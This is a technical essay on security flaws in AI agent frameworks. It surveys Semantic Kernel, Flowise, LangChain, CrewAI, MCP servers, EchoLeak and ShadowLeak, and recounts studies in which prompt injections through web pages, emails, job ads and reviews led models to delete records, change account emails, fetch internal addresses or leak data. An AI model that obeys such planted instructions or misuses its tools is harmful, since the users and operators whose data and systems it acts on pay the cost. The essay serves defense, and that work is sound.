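EasyDeL, another library for running models, parses tool calls written in Python style without running them as Python code. Its parser examines the parse tree and accepts constants, lists and dictionaries, which are sets of labeled values. Anything else, such as a function call, produces an error.

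### A hotel search in Semantic Kernel

Microsoft has described a flaw in its open-source framework, Semantic Kernel. The company's security researchers built a test agent that finds hotels. The hotel records were in an in-memory vector store, which keeps records in the program's memory along with lists of numbers that represent their meaning. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with Paris as the city. The tool filtered the records by city, then ranked the matches by similarity to the request.

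The framework wrote the filter as a piece of Python:

```
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

A lambda is a small function without a name. This one takes a record, x, and returns true if its city is Paris. Semantic Kernel built the lambda's text by pasting the city into a template, then used eval to turn that text into a working function. It did not escape the city name, so a quotation mark in the name had the same effect as in the login query.

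An attacker needed some way to influence the model's input, and the agent had to use this store for its search tool with the default settings. Under those conditions, Microsoft's researchers used a single prompt to start the calculator program on the machine running the agent, a common harmless way to show that an attacker could have started other programs. Their study also covers CVE-2026-25592, a flaw in the same framework in which the model supplied a file path rather than code.

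Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen that someone might put code into a filter. Before running one, the framework parsed it into a syntax tree, Python's version of the parse tree, and applied three protections:

1. The whole text had to be a lambda, which ruled out separate statements such as imports.
2. The names and attributes in the tree could not match a list of dangerous ones.
3. The filter ran without Python's built-in functions, such as those for opening files.

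Requiring a lambda had little effect, because a lambda's body can hold any expression, however long. The list of dangerous names omitted several important ones. The check also examined only names and attributes written in the usual way, although Python has another notation that reaches some of the same things. The researchers' code did not use the built-in functions.

### Why the list could not be completed

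Adding the missing names would have blocked the researchers' prompt, but other prompts could still have worked. Removing the built-in functions available to a filter deletes only their names, and the functions stay in memory. In ordinary Python, even a simple value refers to its type, which refers to related types, and some of these lead to other code in the program. An expression can follow these references to much of the running program without using a forbidden name. A capability system prevents this by giving each piece of code only the references it needs.

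Python also resolves many names while a program runs, so an expression can compute the name of what it accesses, and that name may not appear in the text a checker reads beforehand. No algorithm can decide for every possible expression whether it will eventually reach a forbidden function, so any checker must either reject some safe expressions or accept some dangerous ones. A blocklist accepts some dangerous ones. It also needs updating when a new version of Python or a newly loaded library adds another route to a forbidden function, much as each new sensitive file at Tymshare would have required a change to Hardy's compiler.

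Su and Wassermann's definition of injection suggests a simpler test for the hotel search. A city should be a single string, so the program only has to check that the entire city name is one string leaf in the syntax tree. Semantic Kernel's check searched the whole finished filter for dangerous names, when the text no longer showed which part had come from the model.

### Four layers, and a filter without eval

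The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.39.4 of the Python package. Microsoft lists four layers of protection:

- An allowlist of syntax-tree elements permits comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic, literal values and similar constructs.
- A second allowlist names the functions that a filter may call.
- A blocklist rejects attributes that lead from a value into Python's system of classes.
- The only name that may stand alone is the lambda's own parameter, x.

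Three of these layers accept only known forms, so they now reject constructs the developers didn't think of. That is a considerable improvement, and the remaining blocklist is no longer the main defense. For people who cannot upgrade, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* suggests avoiding the in-memory store in production as a workaround.

The four layers restrict what a filter can do, but they don't by themselves prevent a city name from being run as part of the filter's code. Boolean logic and comparisons are on the allowlist. If the framework still pasted in the city without escaping it, a crafted name could add a condition that is always true, and the search would return every hotel. This is harmless for a public list of hotels, but it would matter if the same kind of filter kept one customer's records away from another.

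A framework can avoid the problem by passing the parts of the filter as data:

```
{"field": "city", "operator": "equals", "value": "Paris"}
```

Ordinary code, written in advance, then does the comparison:

```
FIELDS = {"city", "stars", "price"}
OPERATORS = {"equals": operator.eq, "at_most": operator.le}

def matches(record, field, op, value):
    if field not in FIELDS:
        raise ValueError("unknown field")
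    return OPERATORS[op](record[field], value)
```

The field and the operator each select an entry from a short list. The value can be any text, because the program only compares it with the city in each record. If it contains a quotation mark and some Python, no hotel matches. This is equivalent to a parameterised query, with an allowlist for the parts that a placeholder can't hold. For more complicated searches, the model can supply several conditions joined by "and" or "or", which the program can evaluate one by one.

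The drawback is that users can search only in ways the developer has provided. This matters little for a hotel search, but it is a serious limit for an agent that analyzes data, because its users want calculations that nobody planned for.

### Flowise and its Python validator

Flowise is a tool for building agents by dragging components around a screen. Its CSV Agent answers questions about a spreadsheet by having a model write a Python program and then running it. Flowise checked the program against a blocklist and ran it in Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside JavaScript programs such as web pages.

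CVE-2026-70477 was reported by the Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's program for collecting flaws from researchers and passing them to the developers. According to the report, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026), a prompt injection could make the model write a program that got past the blocklist and ran with the rights of the user running the server. The attacker did not have to log in. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026), Pyodide had no sandbox around it.

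An advisory from April 2026, which Aix-Marseille Université passed on to its subscribers, had listed an earlier fix, version 3.1.0, for prompt injection leading to code execution in the CSV Agent. In May the Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise Airtable_Agent Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) described the same weakness in the component for Airtable, an online database. In June the Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent customReadCSV Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) reported that the CSV Agent also ran another piece of user-supplied text as Python.

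On August 4, the day CVE-2026-70477 became public, GitLab's *CVE-2026-70470* (2026) recorded a second way past the blocklist. It used Unicode characters that look like ordinary letters and reopened the earlier flaws in the CSV and Airtable components. *CVE-2026-70470*, a page from the security company IONIX, traces the problem to a pattern-matching filter written in JavaScript. The filter and Python applied different rules for which characters made up a forbidden name, so Python ran something the filter had not recognized. Language-theoretic security predicts this kind of failure when two parsers read the same input. IONIX classifies the flaw as "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", one of MITRE's standard weaknesses.

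Version 3.1.3 fixed both flaws. But the CSV Agent is designed to run programs, so a better validator can only reduce the number of harmful ones that run. A sandbox would limit the damage from those. Pyodide did not sandbox the code on a Flowise server, because it lets Python code use the surrounding JavaScript program, which can run commands on the host.

### Flaws with no known victims

Each of these reports shows that an outsider's text can reach an interpreter under stated conditions, but they contain very little about how often anyone has exploited this. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), the company's official record of the hotel-search flaw, marks it as not exploited and rates exploitation as unlikely. For the Flowise flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) includes a CISA assessment labeled "poc", meaning that a proof of concept exists but CISA had no evidence of attacks. Wiz found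 no sign that anyone had exploited the vLLM flaw.

Attacks could have gone unnoticed, and Microsoft points out that installing a new version does not show whether someone used the flaw before then. It advises operators to work out when their agent was vulnerable and search the machine's records from that period for unexpected command shells, outgoing connections and new files. The results may be hard to interpret if the agent runs code as part of its normal work, because that can leave similar traces. Each flaw also put only some installations at risk. For example, a Semantic Kernel agent with a different database was safe from the hotel-search flaw, and a vLLM server was safe from the Qwen3-Coder parser flaw if it used a different parser.

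### Queries that the model writes

Some chatbots let people question a database in English. LangChain's SQL chain gave the model the user's question and a description of the tables, and the model wrote a query. LangChain ran the query, added the results to the prompt and asked the model for an answer. A related component, the SQL agent, could run several queries for one question.

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested this design in 2023 with LangChain 0.0.189. They built a job advertisement website whose chatbot had full rights to the database, so only the model could stop a visitor from reading or changing the data. They devised seven attacks and ran each one 30 times with GPT-3.5.

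Three of the attacks used LangChain's standard prompt, which placed no limits on what a query could do. Visitors could delete a table, change another person's phone number or list all users just by asking, and every attempt succeeded. The researchers then added a rule to the prompt telling the model to write only queries that read data. This rule stopped a simple request to ignore the instructions, but a longer message that imitated an earlier, successful exchange got past it every time. Another rule restricted each visitor to their own records. It worked when a visitor openly asked for someone else's email address, but failed when the visitor made a false claim about who was asking.

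In the last two attacks, the harmful text was in a job advertisement, and the victim was another visitor who asked about the jobs on offer. One advertisement made the chatbot answer that there were no jobs. This worked in all attempts with the SQL chain and 60% of attempts with the SQL agent. The other made the SQL agent change a user's email address, which could let the attacker take over the account, and then answer the visitor's question normally. It succeeded in all 30 runs. This resembles second-order SQL injection, except that the stored text needed no quotation marks or SQL syntax, because the model turned a request in English into a valid query.

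The researchers repeated the attacks on six more models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. GPT-4 resisted best. It required more elaborate prompts, and the researchers could not reproduce the email attack on it. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the attack changed the address, but the model either revealed the attack in its answer or repeated the update without finishing. The researchers attributed this to trouble with complex instructions, not to the models recognizing an attack. Two of the smaller models, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to run the SQL agent.

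A parameterised query can't solve this problem, because it protects a structure that the developer has written, and here the model writes the whole query. Pedro and colleagues instead proposed four defenses and tested them on a bookshop application with about two million reviews:

- The chatbot connects to the database with an account that can only read. This stopped all the attacks that changed or deleted data, whatever query the model wrote.
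- A program rewrites each query so that it sees only the current user's rows of a sensitive table. A query for all email addresses then returns one. This stopped the attacks that read other people's data and took about 2 milliseconds.
- The application puts the user's own data into the prompt at the start, so the model has no need to query for it. This also stopped the reading attacks, but it becomes expensive with large amounts of data.
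- A second model inspects query results for injected instructions before the first model sees them. It caught both attacks hidden in stored text and added about 0.4 seconds per query.

The read-only account and the query rewriting don't rely on the model's behavior, so their protection doesn't depend on how a request is worded. An injection can also manipulate the inspecting model, which Pedro and colleagues regard as only a partial measure. They tested it on attacks they had designed before adding it, which is an easier test than attacks from someone who knows it is there. The study treats database permissions as covering whole tables, but PostgreSQL, the database it used, has had row-level security since 2016. With this feature, the database itself applies a condition like the one in the rewritten query, as long as the application tells it who the current user is.

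The success rates are out of date, because all seven models are obsolete and developers have since trained models to give less weight to instructions in retrieved text. LangChain has moved the SQL chain to a separate package for experimental code. But the underlying design is still in use, and a generated query still runs with whatever rights its database connection has. A later record, CVE-2024-12911, describes SQL injection through a prompt in LlamaIndex, another framework.

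### A reserved key in LangChain's saved data

LangChain's dumps function converts messages, prompts and model settings into JSON text, and its loads function rebuilds them. JSON has no notation for LangChain's own objects, so LangChain represents each one as a dictionary with a reserved key, "lc". When loads finds a dictionary with this key, it builds an object. It treats other dictionaries as plain data.

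A user's data can also contain dictionaries, and until December 2025 `dumps` did not distinguish a user's "lc" key from LangChain's own. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) explains that `loads` would therefore treat the user's dictionary as a genuine LangChain object. Like a quotation mark in SQL, the key could be ordinary text or mark a boundary in the format, and the program failed to escape it when it came from outside. Cyata, the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, describes the general error as treating "attacker-shaped data as trusted structure".

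According to GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the core fault was in the functions that save data, but the damage occurred when a program loaded that data, possibly much later. The dangerous dictionary could also come from a model's output. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373*, a prompt injection could control extra fields that accompany a model's response. If the framework saved that response and loaded it again, an outsider's text could become an object even if no user had typed the key.

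The main danger was the theft of secrets. LangChain keeps passwords and access keys out of its saved files by writing a placeholder, which `loads` replaces with the real value from the computer's environment settings. A user's dictionary could imitate the placeholder, and `loads` filled it in by default. The secret would then be in ordinary data that the application might display or send elsewhere. GitLab's severity score of 9.3 reflects this, with the impact rated high for loss of confidentiality, low for unauthorized changes and none for disruption. Unlike Python's pickle, LangChain's format could build only certain classes of object, although an attacker could choose the objects' settings. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) describes the same flaw in LangChain's JavaScript library and warns that building such objects could trigger network calls or file operations.

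Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the core package fixed the Python flaw. They escape the reserved key in users' dictionaries, much as SQL escapes a quotation mark by doubling it, and no longer fill in secrets by default. The developers also gave `loads` an allowlist of the classes it may build. The allowlist offers some protection when an older version saved a file without escaping, or when the escaping goes wrong. A later advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564*, reports a related way around the marker when a program saves data and loads it back. It tells developers never to pass user-controlled data to `loads`, including tool inputs and chat messages. Future versions of LangChain will require developers to specify which objects a saved file may contain.

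## Reported flaws: tool arguments that carry authority

A tool call can do harm even if none of it runs as code. Suppose an agent has a tool that saves a report to a file location given as an argument. The schema declares the location as a string, which could point to last month's report or to the company's payroll file. The tool will write to either file if the account running it has permission. Similarly, a web address determines which machine receives a request, a recipient determines who gets the user's data, and a shell command determines which program runs and which files it works on.

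In each case, the tool uses its own authority to act on a name that the model supplies. If a stranger's text influenced that name, the tool is a confused deputy, like the compiler Hardy described.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, recount a publicly reported case involving a company's customer service chatbot. The chatbot took an order number from a visitor's message and passed it to a lookup function. The function did not check whether the visitor had placed that order, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. Every order number was genuine and correctly formatted. A parameterised query alone would not have helped, because the number never changed the query's structure. The query also needs a condition on the owner:

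```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer = ?
```

The model can supply the order number, but the customer's identity has to come from the login session, which the model can't change.

### A download function offered to the model

Semantic Kernel, the Microsoft framework with the hotel-search flaw, also has a plugin that lets agents run Python in a cloud sandbox. According to Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*, each session runs behind a virtual-machine boundary and can safely run untrusted code. The session has its own file system, so code inside it cannot touch the host, the machine where the agent runs. One helper function uploads files from the host to the session, and another downloads them back. Both functions run on the host with the host's permissions.

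In the version for .NET, Microsoft's software platform, developers offer a function to the model by placing an attribute, a label in square brackets, above it. In simplified form, the download function looked like this:

```
[KernelFunction]
DownloadFileAsync(..., localFilePath)
```

According to Microsoft's documentation, this attribute marks the methods the framework should include when it builds a plugin. Microsoft's researchers found that the download function had the attribute by accident. The framework therefore presented the function and its schema to the model as a tool. This let the model fill in localFilePath, which determines where on the host the function writes the file. The function did not check the path.

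An attacker could use a prompt injection to make this tool save a file of their choice anywhere the agent's process could write. Operating systems run the files in some folders automatically, so this flaw, CVE-2026-25592, could lead to remote code execution on the host. The sandbox contained its code correctly, but the host fetched the file and saved it to the path the model supplied.

The upload function had the reverse problem in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any path on the host, so an injection could make it copy passwords or access keys into the sandbox.

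MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. It includes a CISA assessment from February 9, 2026, three days after publication, that lists no known exploitation.

Microsoft fixed the download function in version 1.71.0. The developers removed the attribute that exposed the function to the model, so the model can no longer call it. They also added a path check for programs that call the function directly. The check canonicalises the path (converts it to the one full form that the operating system would use), then compares the result with an allowlist of folders. The conversion is needed because a path can contain instructions to move up to a parent folder, so its opening characters don't show where it leads.

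Removing the attribute fixes the cause of the flaw. With only the path check, the model could still have written files in the permitted folders, an ability nobody had meant to give it. The check is still useful because a developer's own code might take a file name from an email or a model's answer.

NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026) classifies the flaw as path traversal, in which a program fails to keep a path inside a restricted folder. For people who cannot upgrade, it recommends a filter that checks the path against an allowlist, which is reasonable as a temporary measure. But someone who relied only on this record to find similar flaws elsewhere would search for missing path checks, and might never ask why the model could call the function at all.

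The model's ability to upload files is harder to remove, since an agent that analyzes a spreadsheet has to get it into the sandbox. According to the security company Miggo, developers must now explicitly enable uploads and specify which folders files may come from. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) lists 1.39.3 as the first fixed version of the Python package.

### Paths and addresses that nobody checked

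In the other cases, developers intentionally gave the model these tools but did not limit what the arguments could select.

CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (VU#221883, 2026) describes four flaws that a researcher at Cyata found in the CrewAI framework. Two of them concern tool arguments. A tool for loading JSON files read whatever path it received (CVE-2026-2285), and search tools fetched web addresses without proper validation (CVE-2026-2286).

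The second of these allows server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider gets a server to send requests to places the outsider can't reach. A company's server can often contact internal services, and a cloud server may be able to contact an address that issues its credentials. Such services may accept a request simply because it comes from inside the network, which makes the server's position in the network a form of ambient authority.

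No complete patch existed when the center published its note on March 30, 2026. In a statement added on May 20, CrewAI says that current releases fix all four flaws. The developers wrote one shared function to validate paths and another to validate web addresses, and applied them in more than 20 tools. CrewAI's release notes list these protections under version 1.14.0. Operators can turn the protections off with an environment setting, which may be necessary for an agent that must read unusual locations.

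OSV's *CVE-2026-37007* (2026), published in August, describes a flaw in a CrewAI file-writing tool where a crafted file name could lead to code execution. The flaw affects versions of the tools package up to 1.10.2rc1.

The Markdown converter mcp-markdownify-server had a similar flaw. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to separate programs, called servers, that offer tools. One of this server's tools returns the contents of a Markdown file, a text file with simple formatting marks. The tool's schema, shown on Glama's *get-markdown-file* page in a directory of MCP servers, has one input, a required string described as "Absolute path to file of markdown'd text".

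That description specified what kind of file the model should request, but the original code checked only that the file existed. A prompt injection could therefore make the tool read any file that the server's account could read, as OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025) records. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) demonstrated the flaw with text injected through a web page that the user had asked the agent to fetch.

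The corrected code canonicalises the path and requires a Markdown file extension. If the operator has named a shared folder, the file must also be inside it. The extension check protects most password and key files, since they have other extensions. Without the folder setting, the tool can still read every Markdown file the server can access, which may include private notes.

Snyk, a software security company, reported the flaw on May 6, 2025 and supplied a fix, which the maintainer merged a day later. Three weeks later, Snyk's *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties* (2025) noted that the fix was in the source code but not in a published package, so anyone who installed the latest published package still got the flawed version. OSV now lists 1.0.0 as the first safe version.

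### A concert assistant with an unrestricted URL

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested how often models would pass a harmful web address to a tool. They built TicketOracle, a website with a chatbot that answered questions about concerts. The chatbot had one tool, which sent a request to a given web address and returned the response. An administrative service on the same machine held user records and could delete users and events. It required no login but accepted connections only from that machine, so the chatbot's tool could reach it even though visitors couldn't connect to it directly.

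The researchers deliberately left the tool without any restrictions. They tried four direct attacks, in which a visitor typed the address of an internal service into the chat and gave the model a reason to fetch it:

- finding out whether a service was running at a particular network port
- reading user records
- deleting a user or an event and reporting the result
- making a similar change through an address that returned an empty response

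In a fifth, indirect attack, the instruction was in a concert review. It took effect when another visitor asked about that concert.

For the indirect attack, the researchers also tested a second version of the chatbot, whose system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The table shows how many attempts out of ten succeeded in tests in April 2026.

| Model | Port check | Read records | Delete | Empty response | Review, no list | Review, list in prompt |
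|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was equally vulnerable in every row, so the differences come from the models. Five of the seven carried out at least one direct attack. Gemini 3 Pro Preview never completed a port check but made the requested deletion every time.

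The two models with no failures were among the newest in the test, and the researchers did not try to improve their prompts against them, though an attacker might. The ten attempts also took place in a single conversation, so each could affect the next. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave shorter and firmer refusals as the attempts went on. The lack of failures is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been across ten separate conversations.

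For most attacks, an attempt counted as a success only if the model made the request and repeated the result in its answer. If a model fetched the user records but didn't mention them, the attempt counted as a failure, even though the tool had contacted the internal service. The table may therefore understate how often the tool contacted the service.

The list of addresses in the prompt stopped every direct attack. The paper credits the list with catching bad addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them. According to the paper's description of the setup, however, the model had to apply the list itself, and no program code enforced it. With Llama, the planted review got past the list in all ten attempts by falsely announcing a change to it.

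Llama scored worse with the list than without it, and the researchers conclude that the extra instructions amplified the attack on this model. But they had also changed the review to target the list, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instructions. It does show that a list in the prompt can fail completely with one model and work with six others.

### What schemas and string checks can settle

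TicketOracle's internal addresses were valid web addresses, so a schema requiring a web address, even in strict mode, would have accepted them. A schema can limit authority only if the developer can list the acceptable values in advance. When those values depend on who is asking, as with order numbers, the schema lacks the information needed to check them.

String checks can go further by comparing a value with the current user's folders or a list of approved websites. They work best when the program converts the value to a canonical form and then checks it against an allowlist. Even then, a path or web address may refer to something different by the time it is used, because the file system or network can change after the check.

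*CVE-2026-62240* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in CrewAI's new function for validating web addresses. The function looked up the address once, compared the result with a blocklist and then returned the original text unchanged. Another part of the program used that text to make the request, so the request could reach a destination that the function had not checked. Version 1.15.1 fixed the flaw.

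A more reliable method is to check the destination the program will actually contact and repeat the check if the destination changes. For files, a program can open the file, check what it has opened and then keep using the same file descriptor, so later changes to what the path points to have no effect.

Shell commands are especially hard to check as strings because a checker and a shell may parse the same text differently. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found this problem in coding agents.

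### What a sandbox leaves outside

A sandbox restricts the code inside it but not the agent's tools that run outside it. Semantic Kernel's download function ran on the host, so even a strong sandbox would not have restricted it. In a review of a sandboxed agent, the functions that carry files, credentials or network traffic across the sandbox boundary deserve at least as much attention as the boundary itself.

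The other two CrewAI flaws concern its code interpreter, which normally ran Python in a Docker container to isolate the code from the rest of the machine. If Docker was unavailable, the tool switched to a weaker sandbox based on a blocklist of Python modules. The list omitted a module that can call C functions, which allowed code to escape the sandbox (CVE-2026-2275). The switch to the weaker sandbox has a separate record, CVE-2026-2287.

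CrewAI replied that the tool checked for Docker before each execution and that its documentation described the fallback. But it acknowledged that the silent switch could leave code less isolated than users expected. The company first planned to add the missing module to the blocklist and consider an option to stop when Docker was unavailable. It later removed the code interpreter and now recommends external sandboxes. As with Semantic Kernel's download function, removing the tool ended the exposure, but here some users lost a feature they wanted.

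Network restrictions can also contain a tool. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking all outgoing connections except those to approved destinations. On TicketOracle, this would have stopped the requests to the administrative service whichever model was in use. Blocking offers less protection if the agent needs access to the harmful destination. An email agent, for example, has to reach the mail server, which will deliver to anyone.

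### Tools that ask for less

A narrower tool can avoid many of these checks. TicketOracle's chatbot only had to look up concerts, so it didn't need to choose web addresses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest that the model supply an event identifier and the application build the address:

```
def get_event(event_id):
    if event_id not in KNOWN_EVENTS:
        raise ValueError("unknown event")
    return fetch(EVENT_SERVER + "/events/" + event_id)
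```

The model still chooses which concert to look up, but the developer has fixed the server and the type of request, so a planted review can at worst make the chatbot look up the wrong concert. A tool that saves reports could work the same way, with the model choosing a title and the program choosing the folder and generating the file name.

An identifier that refers to private data still needs an ownership check. The order chatbot gave out strangers' addresses even though its tool accepted only an order number.

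Narrow tools are also less flexible. Each one covers only the tasks its developers anticipated, and a general assistant might need dozens. A coding agent with separate functions for reading files, running tests and formatting code would be safer than one with a shell, but it would fail whenever a project needed another command.

### Arguments that the agent has to choose

Microsoft's researchers draw a general rule from the Semantic Kernel flaws: "Any tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input." Web developers have long treated form fields this way. Visitors can still choose a product or enter a delivery address, but the program must remain safe whatever they enter. Under this rule, a tool's safety does not depend on whether the model resists injection, which is sensible because resistance varied so much between models in the TicketOracle tests.

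The rule is easy to apply when the user has no right to what the argument selects. The order lookup can compare the order's owner with the logged-in customer and reject requests for anyone else's order. This check works whether the order number came from the customer, a planted message or a mistake by the model.

It is much harder to apply when the user does have the right. A user may email anyone, so a check of the user's permissions will accept every recipient. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the meeting notes to everyone who attended, and the attendees' addresses are in an email. The agent can't do the job if the program refuses every address because an attacker may have chosen it, but if the program accepts any valid address, the sender of the email can add one.

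Developers can reduce this risk by limiting recipients to the user's contacts, saving a draft instead of sending the message, or setting a policy on tool calls for each task. They can also require the user's approval for each call, but that works only if the user reads the request carefully. After testing an approval prompt in a coding tool, Snyk expected most people to click "yes" without thinking.

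For an open-ended argument such as a recipient, the rule therefore works better as a warning about the tool than as a specification for a check. A program could make a finer distinction if it knew whether an address came from the user's request or a stranger's email, but an ordinary tool call doesn't record where the address came from.

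## Reported flaws: memory and retrieved documents read as instructions

An agent loses track of where a piece of text came from well before it calls a tool. The loss happens when the framework assembles the prompt. Suppose a company's assistant answers employees' questions with the help of stored documents. In simplified form, the code that prepares the prompt might look like this:

```
prompt = RULES + "\n\nBackground:\n"
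for passage in search(question):
    prompt += passage.text + "\n"
prompt += "\nQuestion: " + question
```

`RULES` holds the developer's instructions, and `search` returns the stored passages that best match the question. One passage may come from the staff handbook and another from a stranger's email. The program could look up each passage's source, but it copies only the text.

The login page built its SQL query the same way, but here the developer has no placeholder to force the model to treat the email only as a value.

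Even so, this code is worse than it has to be. It puts the email in the same message as the developer's rules, so it loses whatever protection comes from training the model to give tool results less authority. A framework that pastes saved memories into the system prompt has a similar flaw, because it presents them as if they came from the developer.

Frameworks deliberately let some of the text they load instruct the model, including tool descriptions, project guidelines and the agent's own notes. An outsider may have written or influenced any of these.

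### Web pages that gave orders to Bing Chat

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code.

The researchers built a mock assistant on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. It could search the web, read and send email, look up addresses and keep notes, but every tool returned prepared content, so the tests did not touch real accounts. In one test, an email caused the assistant to forward the same text to people in the user's address book. Their assistants could then read it, so an injection could spread like a computer worm.

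They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. The researchers hid text in pages on their own computer and played the user. Bing Chat tried to get the user's real name and then to persuade the user to follow a link containing it. The hidden text gave only the goal, and the model generated the persuasive messages itself. Microsoft's filter ended a conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it didn't cover web pages, so the same kind of prompt worked when it came from a page.

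The results with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, were weaker. Planted comments influenced its suggestions in small examples but had much less effect in larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues reported examples without success rates, so their tests showed that these attacks were possible but not how often they would work. The models they tested are long obsolete. Their explanation, that "the data and instruction modalities are not disentangled", is less dated than their results.

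### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chat messages. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes a flaw that researchers at the company Aim Security found in it. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, could send an organization's confidential data to an outsider along this path:

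1. The outsider sends an email to an employee. This requires no account at the company.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. The retriever selects the email, along with internal documents, and adds both to the prompt.
3. The model follows instructions in the email and writes confidential information from the prompt into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The application that displays the answer loads the image automatically, and the request carries the information to the outsider's server.

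Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question for which the retriever selects the email. But a single long email could match questions on many subjects, because retrievers commonly divide long documents into pieces and index each one separately.

Microsoft had protections at several points on this path. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the researchers' email looked like an ordinary business email, which often contains requests to its reader. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it recognized only some of Markdown's link notations, while the application that displayed the answers supported the others too.

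The last protection was an allowlist of websites from which the application could load images. It would have blocked the outsider's server, but it included a Microsoft service that fetched other web addresses on request. That service acted as a confused deputy. So did Copilot, which used the employee's rights to read internal documents for the outsider, who had no right to see them. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent.

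According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. The public announcement followed on June 11. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes remove the overlooked kinds of link and image from content arriving from outside. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside communications out of some prompts.

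Removing the links closes one way for data to leave, although the email can still influence Copilot's answer. Keeping the email out of the prompt prevents that influence too, but Copilot then can't use a customer's email to answer a question about that customer.

Reddy and Gujral also suggest wrapping outside text in labels and telling the model not to obey anything between them. This is easy to add, and it preserves information about the source that the framework would otherwise discard. But it relies on the model to apply the rule, just as TicketOracle's prompt did with its list of permitted addresses. Their proposal to base access on provenance could be stronger if ordinary code enforced it, for example by refusing to combine outside emails and confidential files in one prompt.

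*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both records describe a network attack that needs no login or user action. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against its customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a production system, although the only known thefts were researchers' own tests.

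EchoLeak also had a close predecessor. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make the same product search a user's inbox and hide the results in a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. The main difference is that the earlier attack required the user to click the link, while EchoLeak did not.

Researchers later demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from the research agent's own servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after it was reported, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

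The programmer Simon Willison warns against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak involved all three. Developers can check for this combination, because removing any one part prevents this kind of theft even if the model still follows the planted text. Removing one doesn't prevent other harm, such as a false answer or a deleted file.

### Tool descriptions written by strangers

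The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that the Markdown converter used, lets people add tools to an agent much as they add extensions to a browser. Each MCP server sends a list of its tools, with their schemas and descriptions, to the agent's application (the client), which normally puts the list into the prompt.

A server's author writes part of the prompt through the tool descriptions, which the model reads before it uses any of the tools. An email assistant can treat instructions inside an email as suspicious. But a tool description is supposed to contain guidance, such as a rule that the tool accepts only dates after 2000, so the client can't simply tell the model to ignore it.

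Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025) shows how a malicious author could abuse this. The security company's researchers tested Cursor, a popular code editor with an agent, by setting up a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read private files, including a key for logging in to other computers, and to pass their contents to the tool in an extra text field. The agent did so. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window didn't show the field's full contents.

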